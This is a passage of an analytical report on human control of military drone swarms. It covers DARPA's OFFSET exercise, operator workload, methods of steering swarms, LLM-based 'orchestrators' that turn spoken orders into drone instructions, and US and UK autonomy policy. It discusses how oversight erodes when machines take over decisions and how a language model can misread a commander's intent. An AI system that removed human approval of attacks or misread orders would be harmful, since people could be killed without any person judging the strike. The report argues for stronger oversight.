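The largest number of vehicles an operator can handle may also be more than an army should use. One of the studies assigned costs to fuel, missed targets and delays, and found that the total was lowest with two to four strike aircraft, although performance was predicted to fall sharply only beyond about five. Having too few aircraft leads to missed targets, while having too many adds the cost of aircraft waiting for the operator.

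### A hundred vehicles in a mock town

The fan-out formulas assume that the operator helps each vehicle separately. Alternatively, the operator can give goals to the group and let software divide up the work. Cummings, How and colleagues, in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, explain that this is attractive because planning software assigns tasks and routes faster than people can.

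The US military research agency DARPA tried having one person supervise a large number of vehicles in its OFFSET programme. Teams sent swarms of small aircraft and ground vehicles into mock towns that the army uses for training. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied one team's operators, whom the programme called swarm commanders, at the final exercise in November 2021. They concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types.

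The operator stood in a room without a view of the swarm, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. On 16 November, one operator sent out 74 different vehicles in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles, and the operator had deployed 103 by the end of the shift, though not necessarily all at the same time. The next day, the same operator had more than 100 vehicles, all simulated, carrying out tasks at once. In the largest shift, two operators shared 190 real and simulated vehicles and deployed 110.

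Adams and colleagues estimated the operators' workload every five seconds from their heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and from the noise in the room. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377, or about 3%, were above the threshold for overload. That share rose to 16% for the operator working while important visitors watched on 16 November. The longest continuous overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds and happened the next day, while the team was struggling with a faulty communications network.

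The 3% figure is less certain than it looks. No eye tracker would fit under the headset, so Adams and colleagues couldn't measure visual workload, which one of the operators considered the largest part of the job. Instead they used an average from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft, which can't show moments when there was too much to look at. On the other hand, stress raised the operators' heart rate and breathing, which probably made their physical workload look too high. The study also had only two operators, who had both helped develop the system and worked on the project for four years, so the results don't show how an ordinary soldier would cope.

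The number of working vehicles also changed constantly, as simulated enemies disabled some and others returned for new batteries. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) concerns such changes in swarm size, which experiments with a fixed number of vehicles leave out.

### How much the operators decided

Most of the swarm's activity followed plans that the team had written and tested in simulation before the shift. Each plan grouped "tactics", such as searching the outside of a building, into phases. The operator loaded the plan and released each phase with a virtual button. On 16 November, the opening plan contained eight tactics, each for several vehicles. Software could choose which vehicles to send, and the vehicles computed their own routes. Aircraft with low batteries could have others replace them.

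One operator said that running a plan took little work but caused a lot of anxiety, because a single wrong signal could have serious consequences. The operator had no real way to change the plan once it was running. To respond to new information, the operators created extra tactics, for example to investigate a building or free vehicles that were blocking one another. Oregon State University quotes Adams comparing the operator to a quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments.

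The work became much harder when operators had to deal with individual vehicles. One operator felt "red lined" during a shift that required picking out only simulated aircraft from a launch area that also held real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. The same operator described "flying blind" at another time, when the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date. Both situations were closer to the older experiments, in which the operator had to attend to each vehicle separately.

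The operators also had help from people who watched for safety hazards, changed batteries and managed the network, and from a colleague who told them which plans and tactics to use. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another swarm built to OFFSET's objectives, with the human work divided among five roles. The swarm commander follows the overall situation but doesn't directly command the swarm. An operator turns the mission plan into tactics, a "health engineer" monitors the vehicles and their communications, and two further roles cover operations and support in the field. "One operator per hundred vehicles" is therefore a poor guide to how many people a swarm needs.

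### Keeping vehicles working and judging their attacks

OFFSET made targets easy to identify. Printed tags, similar to QR codes, stood for enemies, civilians, bombs and other objects. When a vehicle's camera read a tag, software identified the object, showed its icon on the operator's display and triggered any response required of the vehicle, so the operator didn't have to decide whether a blurred figure was carrying a weapon. The team had tried live video at earlier exercises but found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor and the network could carry few of them. Adams and colleagues accept that less reliable recognition, or even a few video feeds, could increase the operator's workload.

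The exercise is good evidence that one trained person can keep about a hundred vehicles busy with useful tasks, but almost no evidence that one person can judge the attacks of a hundred vehicles. Adams and colleagues measured workload, which may be low because the operator has the vehicles under control or because the machines are making the decisions.

Fan-out has the same limitation, because somebody has to choose what counts as acceptable performance. Suppose a loitering munition operates alone for 180 seconds, the neglect time used earlier, then proposes a target and waits for approval, which takes the operator 30 seconds. The basic estimate is seven munitions. If the army lets the munitions attack without approval, so that each needs only a new search area after 3,570 seconds (about an hour), the estimate rises to 3,570 / 30 + 1 = 120. This counts as an improvement in fan-out, although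 the army has removed most of the operator's decisions and the operator is no more capable than before.

For a weapon, it therefore makes sense to calculate a second limit, the number of attacks an operator can judge. Suppose 100 drones are searching a town without needing any other help, and each reports one possible target an hour. The operator needs a minute to compare each report with a picture and a map. If the operator can be busy 70% of the time, that allows at most 42 checks an hour. The other 58 reports must wait, go unanswered, or lead to attacks that no person has judged.

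If several reports arrive together, as the attacking drones did in the base-defence example, some will wait even longer. The operator could save time by making one decision for the whole group, but then nobody would judge each target individually, as with the scattered tank formation described earlier.

The alternative is to add people. At 42 checks an hour each, three operators could judge all 100 reports, but they would also have to spend time coordinating. When OFFSET's two operators divided the town between them, one found the work easier, but the other found it harder because they had to keep explaining what they were doing and work out which operator had caused events near the boundary.

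## How a person directs a swarm

The OFFSET operators kept about a hundred vehicles busy by giving most of their orders to groups and letting each vehicle work out its own part. How much control such an order gives a person depends on how the vehicles carry it out.

### Local rules and group behaviour

In the 1980s Craig Reynolds animated a flock of birds by giving every bird the same three rules: avoid colliding with your neighbours, match their speed and direction, and stay close to them. The birds flocked, although no rule described a flock and no bird led it. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) describes robot swarms that work in much the same way. Each robot runs its own copy of a program and responds to its own state, its surroundings and nearby robots. Such a swarm can lose or gain members without anyone writing a new plan.

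It can be hard to predict the group's behaviour from its rules. One model of animal groups sets the distances at which an animal moves away from others, lines up with them, or moves towards them. Depending on these distances and on where the animals start, the same program produces a loose cluster, a rotating ring, or a group travelling in parallel. Each movement also changes what the neighbours sense, so small differences can spread. Ten drones form 45 pairs that might affect each other, and forty drones form 780. Programmers often also add some randomness so that the vehicles don't all do the same thing at once.

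*The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019), a study for a network of European think tanks, explains that engineers usually get the group behaviour they want by trial and error. They change the rules slightly, run the swarm again and see what happens. They can check that each vehicle follows its rules, but this doesn't prove what the group will do. Most tests also take place in simulations or laboratories, without the disturbances that cause much of the unpredictability outdoors. Verbruggen thinks researchers might eventually solve this problem.

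Some swarms are more predictable than others. In some, a central vehicle or several "squad leaders" assign tasks to the rest. In others, the vehicles vote or hold an auction, in which the drone that can do a job most efficiently wins it. In the least predictable swarms, the vehicles coordinate only by reacting to one another, as starlings do.

*Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a report for UNIDIR, compares several ways of passing orders through a swarm and finds that none is best at everything. A central vehicle makes the swarm more predictable, but an enemy can cripple the swarm by destroying that vehicle. A rule for replacing the leader helps, such as choosing the surviving drone with the lowest tail number. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli ranked the methods theoretically, using the literature and interviews, because they had no military swarms in service to study.

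### One order or many

Kolling and colleagues describe the operator's burden in the way computer scientists describe the work a program has to do. If *n* is the number of vehicles, there are three cases:

- **Constant, or O(1).** The operator draws one search area on a map and the vehicles divide it up. The order takes no longer for a hundred vehicles than for ten.
- **Proportional to the number of vehicles, or O(*n*).** The operator deals with each vehicle in turn, so twice as many vehicles take twice as long.
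- **Faster than proportional, or O(>*n*).** The operator also has to stop the vehicles from interfering with one another, as when several robots push the same box.

One of their examples of the proportional case is an operator who must authorise each release of a weapon. An armed swarm can therefore take a single order to search an area and still need a separate decision for every attack. Splitting the swarm also adds work, because each group may need its own orders. Roughly,

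operator's time = groups × time per order + proposed attacks × time per check.

An operator who spends 30 seconds on an order to each of three groups and a minute checking each of 20 proposed attacks needs 21.5 minutes. If the swarm doubles in size and proposes 40 attacks, the operator needs 41.5 minutes, even though orders still take 90 seconds. Better coordination between the vehicles reduces only the time spent on orders, which was already small.

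### Five ways of steering

| Method | What the person specifies | What the swarm decides | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a behaviour | An item on a prepared list, such as "search" or "surround" | Which vehicles do what, and by which route | Nothing on the list suits the situation |
| Setting parameters | Numbers in the rules, such as the spacing between vehicles | The pattern that results | A small change produces an unexpected pattern |
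| Guiding leaders | The course of one or a few vehicles | How the others respond | The others lose contact with the leader |
| Marking areas | Places to search or avoid | How each vehicle responds when it detects a mark | The mark remains after the facts have changed |
| Assigning goals | The result and the limits | The plan | The plan achieves the goal in a way the person would have rejected |

Verbruggen expects that choosing a behaviour will be the most common method in battle. The US Naval Postgraduate School has been developing "playbooks" of tactics for this purpose, similar to the plans the OFFSET operators used. A playbook makes a swarm more predictable, but it contains only the tactics its designers thought of beforehand, which may not include the one the operator needs.

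The operator also has to know what each behaviour will do. In one experiment that Kolling and colleagues describe, participants tried to cover as much of an area as possible by telling a simulated swarm either to spread out or to gather. They chose correctly about 60% of the time at first and 80% after 50 attempts. This shows that people can learn how a swarm behaves, although participants still made mistakes after practice, even with only two options.

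Weapons that follow a playbook can also hit the wrong target. In December 2020 the US military's Golden Horde programme tested two weapons that chose between programmed behaviours based on their surroundings, and they bombed the wrong target, according to Beyond the Horizon's *Drone swarms coming sometime to a war near you just not today*.

Engineers usually set parameters during design, because their effects are hard to foresee. But a boundary in space or time is easy for a commander to understand. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 tiny drones, planners asked for each drone's flight plan. There were no such plans because the drones chose their own paths in flight, so the planners had to learn to ask for a "box" of airspace instead. A box is even more useful for an armed swarm, since it limits where attacks can happen whatever pattern the drones form. It works only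 while the drones know where they are, which an enemy may prevent by jamming satellite navigation.

Steering one robot, the leader, to influence the rest gives the operator more detailed control. In a small study of a simulated search for radiation, swarms that people guided this way found the sources significantly better than a fully autonomous swarm. But steering a leader requires a fast radio link.

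Marking areas needs less attention. Some researchers have used "virtual pheromones", a digital version of the scent trails that ants leave, to control up to 50,000 simulated robots. However, Kolling, Sycara and colleagues (2013), in *Human Swarm Interaction*, found that untrained operators in a simulated foraging task did better by choosing behaviours than by marking areas. Simple autonomous swarms did better than the human operators in open ground, but the operators adapted better to obstacles. This gives some support for leaving routine searching to the swarm and using people where the surroundings are complicated.

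Assigning a swarm goals is the method closest to how commanders direct people. A NATO publication proposed a swarm that calculates the penalties and rewards of each action against a goal, such as minimising the damage that fast attack boats do to a ship. The danger is that the calculation covers only what somebody has included. If it has no penalty for sinking a fishing boat, nothing in it would stop the swarm from doing so.

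### Orders that come too early

Sycara (2016) reports that a swarm can do better if its operator waits before giving an order, an effect she and her colleagues call "neglect benevolence". This happens because a swarm needs time to settle after each order, and a new order can arrive while its members are still out of position. Operators usually assume instead that a machine does worse the longer they ignore it.

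An operator's order can split a swarm if only some of the drones receive it. Suppose that drones can detect one another up to 100 metres away. The swarm has just passed on both sides of a tower, and its two halves are 90 metres apart and moving back together at 2 metres per second. Only the left half receives the operator's orders. The right half copies its neighbours' new course only after tracking it for two seconds. When the operator orders a left turn, the left half turns away at 15 metres per second while the right half continues ahead at the same speed. They are more than 100 metres apart in less than a second, so the right half loses contact before it copies the turn.

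If the operator had waited 20 seconds, the halves would have been only 50 metres apart. Two seconds after the order, they would have been about 85 metres apart and still in contact, and the whole swarm would have turned.

In a simulated search for targets, operators who sent frequent orders did worse than those who let the swarm adjust. This may be partly because operators sent more orders when the search was already going badly. But researchers have proved mathematically that neglect benevolence, where waiting before giving an order improves the swarm's performance, occurs in some simple systems. In another experiment, participants gradually learned when to order a swarm to change formation, and a display that used the swarm's own control rules seemed to help.

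Waiting for a swarm to settle is a poor option in combat, and Verbruggen doubts that swarms suit tasks that need constant control or quick decisions. Delay is unacceptable when the order is to stop an attack, so every armed drone needs to obey that order directly, whatever its neighbours are doing.

### How much freedom a swarm has

Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, review four levels of autonomy that Mi and colleagues defined for swarms of uncrewed vehicles:

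- **Manual operation.** The operator makes all the decisions and carries out the actions.
- **Human-oriented semi-autonomy.** The swarm does part of the work but often relies on the operator's instructions.
- **Machine-oriented semi-autonomy.** The swarm acts alone most of the time and informs the operator of important events.
- **Full autonomy.** The swarm performs the task without human intervention.

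Hussein and Abbass use "automation" for what a swarm can do and "autonomy" for the freedom people give it, a distinction much like the one Bradshaw and colleagues drew between self-sufficiency and self-directedness.

The four levels are too general to describe an armed swarm. One swarm might rely on the operator for its search area and then attack without approval, while another might search by itself but wait for approval before every attack. The second swarm has more freedom of movement but leaves the operator with much more control over force. Verbruggen also points out that a swarm involves two relationships, one between the person and the swarm and another between each vehicle and the group. For example, a person can select each target while the drones decide among themselves which of them will attack it.

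The level of automation can also change during a mission. In an "adaptable" system the person changes it, in an "adaptive" system the software does, and in a "mixed-initiative" system they share the decision. Leaving the choice to the person adds to their work, so the software might take over when time is short. This is sensible for avoiding a collision, but for attacks it could remove the need for approval just when many possible targets appear at once. It would be safer to let the software take over more of the flying and searching but let only a person change who approves attacks.

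### Orders in ordinary language

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli wrote in 2020 that nobody could reasonably expect robots to carry out an order such as "take that hill". A swarm could go to an area, look for red things and form a protective boundary around them, but only after a programmer had defined "red thing" and "protective boundary". AI language models offer a way round this by turning an ordinary sentence into detailed instructions.

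In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), together with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, opened a competition with up to $100 million in awards for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". This software would translate a commander's intent from voice, text or touch into instructions for machines (DIU, 2026). According to Defense One (2026), the wider aim is to let commanders direct groups of different drones from different makers.

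DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge* (2026) reports that SpaceX and its AI company xAI joined the contest. Google submitted a successful proposal but withdrew in February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). On 19 November the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the programme, and one of the officers involved says in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) that it is building capabilities that reduce the operator's workload. As OFFSET showed, a low workload can also mean that the machines are making the decisions.

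The weak point is the translation. Suppose a commander says, "Clear the north bank before six and stay away from the hospital."

| Words | What the commander means | What the drones might receive |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear" | Find out whether anyone is there | Attack anything on the target list |
| "The north bank" | The stretch opposite the bridge | The whole bank, as far as the edge of the map |
| "Before six" | Finish by six | Start by six |
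| "Stay away from the hospital" | Do it no harm, including from blast | Don't fly within 100 metres of its old address |

A soldier would probably fill these gaps from knowledge of the mission's purpose, or ask. A language model can also request clarification, but only if it detects that the order is unclear. Meaning can also be lost when the drones report back. "North bank clear" could mean that they searched everywhere and found nobody, or that they found nothing their cameras could recognise.

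The software can turn the order into a fixed plan and show it to the commander before launch, with the area, permitted targets, times and limits marked on a map. The commander can then correct mistakes, such as a 100-metre circle around the wrong building. This depends on the commander reading the plan carefully, and people often stop checking a machine's proposals carefully once they trust it.

According to Breaking Defense, the orchestrator would in theory let an ordinary service member direct a group of vehicles without special training. Plain language removes the need to learn menus and commands, but the operator still needs to know how the swarm behaves, what its sensors miss and when an order will do harm. Patriot crews knew which buttons to press, but they lacked this deeper knowledge, and that was the problem. General Frank Donovan, who leads the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group,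 wants the human to keep "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why", which will take more than a good voice interface.

### Swarms in combat

Many drones in the air at once aren't necessarily a swarm. Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show for the 2018 Winter Olympics, but an outside computer commanded each one. Verbruggen suggests the term "proto-swarms" for attacks that use several systems without coordination between them. A practical test of a true swarm is whether the other members can take over the work of one that the enemy shoots down. Drones on preset routes carry on as before. An observer on the ground often can't tell which kind they are watching, because the difference is in the software.

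Militaries have been slower to use swarms than officials promised. In February 2019 the British defence secretary said the country would field swarming drones by the end of that year. UNIDIR's *Robotic Swarms* (April 2020) listed American, European, Chinese and Turkish projects, none of which was said to be operational. Later in 2020 Azerbaijan and Armenia used large numbers of drones and loitering munitions against each other. In *Drone swarms*, Verbruggen (2021) treats that war as a glimpse of the future but expects swarms to arrive only later.

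TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones*, which covers the 2026 competition, describes true military swarming as still largely unproven in combat. Russia has launched hundreds of long-range drones at Ukraine in a single night, but such an attack can overwhelm air defences without any coordination in flight, so its size isn't evidence of a swarm. The Russian V2U can reportedly choose its own targets, but a drone could do that without cooperating with any other. News outlets have reported some uses that are closer to true swarming, by Israel in Gaza in 2021 and by Ukrainian units with software that lets a few drones divide an attack between them. These groups were far smaller than the swarms in the OFFSET exercise.

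### Testing control of a forty-drone swarm

Since there is so little experience to draw on, it helps to work through an imaginary case. A commander sends forty drones to destroy rocket launchers. Thirty carry cameras and ten carry warheads. When a camera drone finds something that its software labels a launcher, the armed drones hold an auction and the nearest one wins the attack. The commander can choose between two orders:

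| | Open order | Bounded order |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 4 km by 4 km, including a village | 2 km by 1 km of empty fields |
| Time limit | 3 hours | 30 minutes |
| Decision to attack | The swarm attacks whatever it labels a launcher | The operator approves each target |
| If the radio link fails | The swarm continues to attack | No drone may begin its dive |

**Foreseeing where force will fall.** With the open order, the commander knows only that up to ten strikes may fall somewhere in 16 square kilometres. With the bounded order, the area is 2 square kilometres and the operator knows each target before the strike. Nobody can predict the drones' exact paths in either case. If a person approves every target, the paths affect only which drone attacks it. But with the open order, the swarm uses its ten warheads on the first ten objects it labels launchers. The drones' paths help determine which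 objects those are, so they can affect who is killed.

The radio link limits how much video the operator can watch. If it carries 8 megabits per second and a usable video needs 2, the operator can watch four of the thirty cameras at once. But a 200-kilobyte still picture takes only a fifth of a second to send, so the drones can send one with every proposed target.

Kolling and colleagues describe an experiment in which people steered a foraging swarm about as well knowing only its centre and average direction as knowing every robot's position. An operator can therefore steer without much of the position data, but can't judge an attack without seeing the target and its surroundings.

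If each camera drone reports one possible target an hour, the operator receives 15 reports in 30 minutes. At a minute each, the operator can check them all in half that time. But if five arrive together, the operator decides on the last one five minutes after it was reported. By then a farmer may have parked a tractor beside the launcher, so the operator needs a new picture before approving the attack.

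If the enemy jams the link, an order to stop may never arrive, and under the open order the swarm could keep attacking for the rest of its three hours. Some researchers cited by Verbruggen doubt that, even with a working link, an operator could reliably abort a mission if a swarm began to behave dangerously.

The bounded order avoids relying on a stop message. Each armed drone needs a permission signal that expires after 30 seconds, and it can't begin its dive without a current one. If the dive takes ten seconds and the drone accepts no commands during it, the last possible strike comes 40 seconds after the last signal. The commander can calculate this delay before launch and decide whether it is acceptable. But an enemy can prevent attacks by jamming the link. Barca's *A review of human swarm interaction* calls for more research on directing swarms over poor links. An army would need to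 test such a mechanism under jamming before relying on it.

Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* asks whether control is meaningful if a person supervises a fleet of drones but can't intervene in real time. Control is not meaningful for the open order over a village, because too much can change in three hours. A 40-second gap over empty fields is much easier to defend.

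Verbruggen worries that people may feel less responsible when they use many connected systems at once, and that it may be unfair to hold an operator accountable for a swarm they struggle to control. With the open order, the operator decides nothing about any particular attack, so it would be wrong to blame them. The commander who gave the order should answer for it, but can do so properly only if they understood what the swarm might do.

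Under the bounded order, the operator is responsible for each approval. The commander is responsible for the area, the time limit and choosing an operator who was ready for the job. An investigator would need the picture the operator saw, the time it was taken and the time the operator approved the attack. The auction record would show why a particular drone attacked, but not why the software labelled the object a launcher. The commander also has to account for armed drones that crash without exploding. They remain dangerous to anyone who later works in those fields, so the swarm should record where each one fell.

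## Control through testing, review and law

In the forty-drone example, each armed drone needs a permission signal that expires after 30 seconds. That safeguard exists only if an engineer designs it, testers try it under jamming, and the army refuses to buy drones without it. People who never see the operator's screen make these decisions, often years before an attack.

### Shneiderman's three layers of oversight

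Shneiderman's *Bridging the Gap Between Ethics and Practice* (2020) makes 15 recommendations for AI systems: five for the team that builds a system, five for the organisation that employs the team, and five for outside bodies that oversee both. He wrote them mainly with civilian industry in mind. A secret weapon programme could follow some of them much more easily than others.

The engineering team should test thoroughly, check for bias, and design screens that explain the machine's outputs. It should also keep audit trails, which are time-stamped records of the machine's sensor data, its outputs and what people then did. Shneiderman models these on the flight recorder in an airliner. Secrecy is a small obstacle, because investigators with a security clearance can read a secret log. Preserving the log is harder, because a loitering munition destroys its recorder when it strikes. It has to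 transmit the record before the dive, and the enemy may be jamming the link.

The organisation should build a safety culture, in which leaders put safety first and staff report failures and near misses. In air defence, a near miss might be a crew noticing just before launch that the "missile" on their screen is an airliner. These reports are valuable because near misses usually far outnumber accidents. If crews catch 19 of every 20 friendly aircraft that their system mislabels, then for each one they shoot down, there are 19 near misses that could reveal the fault.

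People report near misses only if they don't expect to be punished. Since 1976 American pilots have sent such reports to NASA, which removes their names, rather than to the regulator that could take away their licences. An army could copy this system inside a secret programme, but the reports would also list the weapon's weaknesses, so it would share them with as few people as possible. Allied aircrews flying near the weapon would have good reason to want the reports but might lack the clearance to read them.

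Secrecy does the most harm to independent oversight. Shneiderman wants regulators, outside auditors, insurers, campaign groups and professional bodies to check what companies do. Campaign groups can't examine a weapon they don't know about. Insurers have little reason to examine one, because under a 1988 US Supreme Court decision American manufacturers are often not liable for a design defect if the government approved the design and the manufacturer warned the government of known dangers.

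That leaves official auditors, legislators who can see classified information, and test offices that don't answer to the programme's managers. In 1983 Congress created one such office in the Pentagon, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. In May 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to cut its staff to 46, about half the previous number. The cut shows that an official who wants weapons quickly can shrink the office that might delay them, though it doesn't prove that anyone now tests weapons badly.

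Some openness is possible even about secret equipment. The British, for example, published their findings on the Tornado within about a year.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designs that leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but bans no type of weapon. It relies on testing, well-designed controls and approval by senior officials to secure that judgment.

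A weapon must pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. It must also complete an attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The armed services must keep monitoring a weapon after they field it, and identify when a change in its design or surroundings calls for new tests.

The controls must show trained operators which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. That requirement addresses the confusion over modes in Hawley's account of the F/A-18. The directive also calls for technology and data sources that "relevant personnel" can understand and audit. This is close to Shneiderman's audit trail, but the auditors may all work for the department.

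Most new autonomous weapons need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must agree, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters service, the same officials must agree again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially. The Congressional Research Service notes that the deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

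Several kinds of weapon don't need senior review at all:

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Munition that hunts radars unsupervised | Yes | Autonomous, and used to attack |
| Strike swarm that an operator can only halt | Yes | Supervised, but not used for defence |
| Interceptor that always waits for approval | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Automatic battery that protects a staffed base from sudden or mass attack, with a crew who can halt it | No | Supervised defence against objects |
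| Microwave device that picks out drones and disables their electronics | No | Non-lethal, and aimed at objects |
| Land mine | Outside the directive | The directive excludes mines |

The exemption for defensive batteries covers weapons whose crews have very little time to react. The intended targets must be objects rather than people, but there may be people inside those objects. Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit the exemption, and Patriot missiles killed three airmen in 2003. Exempt weapons still need testing, clear controls and ordinary purchasing approval, and officials must record why they are exempt. However, these weapons don't undergo the two reviews by senior officials from outside the programme.

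Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought the new version added no major limits but turned a vague review into a procedure people could follow, with a flow chart and a working group to help them. A clear procedure may even speed up the development of autonomous weapons, because developers know what they have to prove.

### Whether the 2023 text still stands

The 2023 definitions were still in use in July 2026, when Just Security argued that they needed an update rather than an overhaul. Human Rights Watch had earlier criticised the Pentagon for keeping the 2012 phrase about human judgment without clarifying it. According to trade press reports, Hegseth's autumn announcements on drones did not replace the directive, so it probably still stands. But it is only departmental policy, so the secretary can rewrite it, and a 2023 law requires only that he tell Congress within 30 days.

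He can also weaken the directive without rewriting it. His AI strategy of January 2026 treats testing and certification as possible "blockers" and provides for a board that can waive non-statutory requirements, which include the directive.

US rules for counter-drone weapons put pressure on officials to avoid delay. Hegseth issued new rules in late September, and a spokesperson said the department's counter-drone task force would not tolerate slow bureaucracy (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A revised version followed on 5 November. Officials must record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Completed legal reviews go to the department's lawyers through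 the task force's own legal adviser.

These rules may make little formal difference, since a supervised weapon that defends a base from drones usually needs no senior review anyway, but they could change how officials behave. An official who delays a weapon to ask for another test now creates a record of the delay. Vincent mentions no matching duty to record the risk of acting too soon, such as a near miss with a friendly helicopter. Delay is dangerous, because drones can kill people while a request awaits approval. But if an organisation records only delays, its officials will tend to act too soon more often.

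Hegseth is also changing who buys and runs these weapons. In the summer he created a single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, the military's twelfth combatant command, one of the large headquarters that direct American forces (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each armed service will set up its own part of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

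The command doesn't exist yet. Vincent reports that its planners want it to begin work by 1 October 2027 and intend to send President Trump their choice of commander by 7 January. It needs authorisation from Congress, and the planners want it to have some of the powers of an armed service. According to their memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't legislate.

Those powers matter for testing because the directive assigns the design and testing of weapons to the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies. If the new command develops weapons itself, the Pentagon will need to add it to that list or make one of the listed bodies responsible. The two rounds of senior approval apply no matter who develops the weapon, unless somebody waives them.

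The command could also improve human control. Its planners were due to instruct the services by 4 December on career fields for robotics. Hawley complained that Patriot crews moved to other jobs before they became expert, and a separate career in uncrewed systems could keep people in the work longer. However, the mission statement Vincent quotes is about building cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers, and nothing in it concerns the people who will supervise them.

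### Britain's "human-centricity"

Britain's Ministry of Defence published five ethical principles for AI in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022): human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reliability, and reducing bias and harm. Human-centricity requires the ministry to assess how a system will affect people, for better and worse, throughout the system's life. Those people include the ministry's own staff, civilians and the targets of an attack. The principle differs from Shneiderman's programme, despite the similar name.

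This fills a gap in Shneiderman's framework, which starts with the user. For the forty-drone swarm, a British team would have to consider the villagers and the farmer who later works among unexploded warheads, as well as the operator. But the principle only requires the ministry to consider these effects and sets no limit on them. The ministry accepts that a system may be unethical if its harms outweigh its benefits, or ethically desirable if it leads to better outcomes.

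Human control falls under the principle of responsibility, which is separate from human-centricity and calls for clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life. A weapon that attacked without human approval could therefore satisfy human-centricity. It might also satisfy responsibility if the ministry could show that people controlled it by other means.

*Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) sets rules for putting the principles into practice. Project teams assess ethical risks as they develop a system, riskier projects need approval at a higher level, and each main part of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for AI. Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions also requires Britain to check whether any new weapon would be illegal. The United States hasn't joined that agreement but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

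The British rules cover AI throughout defence, while the American directive covers weapon systems. Software that only recommends targets, as Maven reportedly did before the Minab strike, probably falls outside the directive even though it can affect who dies. Britain, however, has no official definition of an autonomous weapon, so it has no equivalent of the American rule that such weapons go to senior officials. A House of Lords committee asked for a definition in *Proceed with Caution* (2023), but the government declined. A British project team that underestimates the risk of its own weapon may therefore avoid the closest scrutiny.

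### Certifying the weapon

Mary Cummings, who ran the Tomahawk experiments and was once a US Navy fighter pilot, thinks campaigners for meaningful human control expect too much of people. Tired and hurried operators make mistakes, and even planners with plenty of time can pick the wrong target. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken its location for that of another building. The guidance systems worked, and having another person press a button would not have prevented the strike.

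In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Cummings proposed "meaningful human certification" instead of meaningful human control. People would still make the strategic decision about what to attack, but an autonomous weapon could carry out the attack only if rigorous tests had shown that it outperformed people in similar circumstances by a safety margin. She regarded image recognition based on machine learning as too easily confused to pass such tests.

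Under her proposal, people examine the weapon during testing, when they have time to think. Testers can repeat an attack a thousand times, change one detail and see whether the weapon still behaves correctly, which an operator with 20 seconds can't do. They might have found the husky classifier's flaw by showing it a husky in the snow.

The difficulty is the number of tests. If a weapon makes a mistake with probability *p* each time it meets a friendly aircraft, its chance of passing *n* tests without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, testers need enough faultless tests to make that chance 5% or less:

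(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3 / *p*.

Testers therefore need about 30,000 error-free tests to show that a weapon mislabels fewer than one friendly aircraft in 10,000. At that rate, the weapon would still mislabel about four aircraft over the 2003 campaign, as in the earlier Patriot example. To show that the expected number is below one, testers would need about 123,000 error-free tests.

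Nobody can fly that many test missions, so most of the tests would have to be simulations. A simulation covers the faults that its programmers thought of. Several faults combined to cause the loss of the Tornado, and it is hard to be confident that anyone would have simulated that combination.

A certificate also goes out of date, because an enemy can paint a truck, copy a radar signal or learn which shapes the software ignores, and a software update may introduce new errors. The directive therefore requires a new review after substantial changes, but drone makers in Ukraine change their designs every few weeks. An army that had to repeat 30,000 tests after each update would soon stop either updating or testing.

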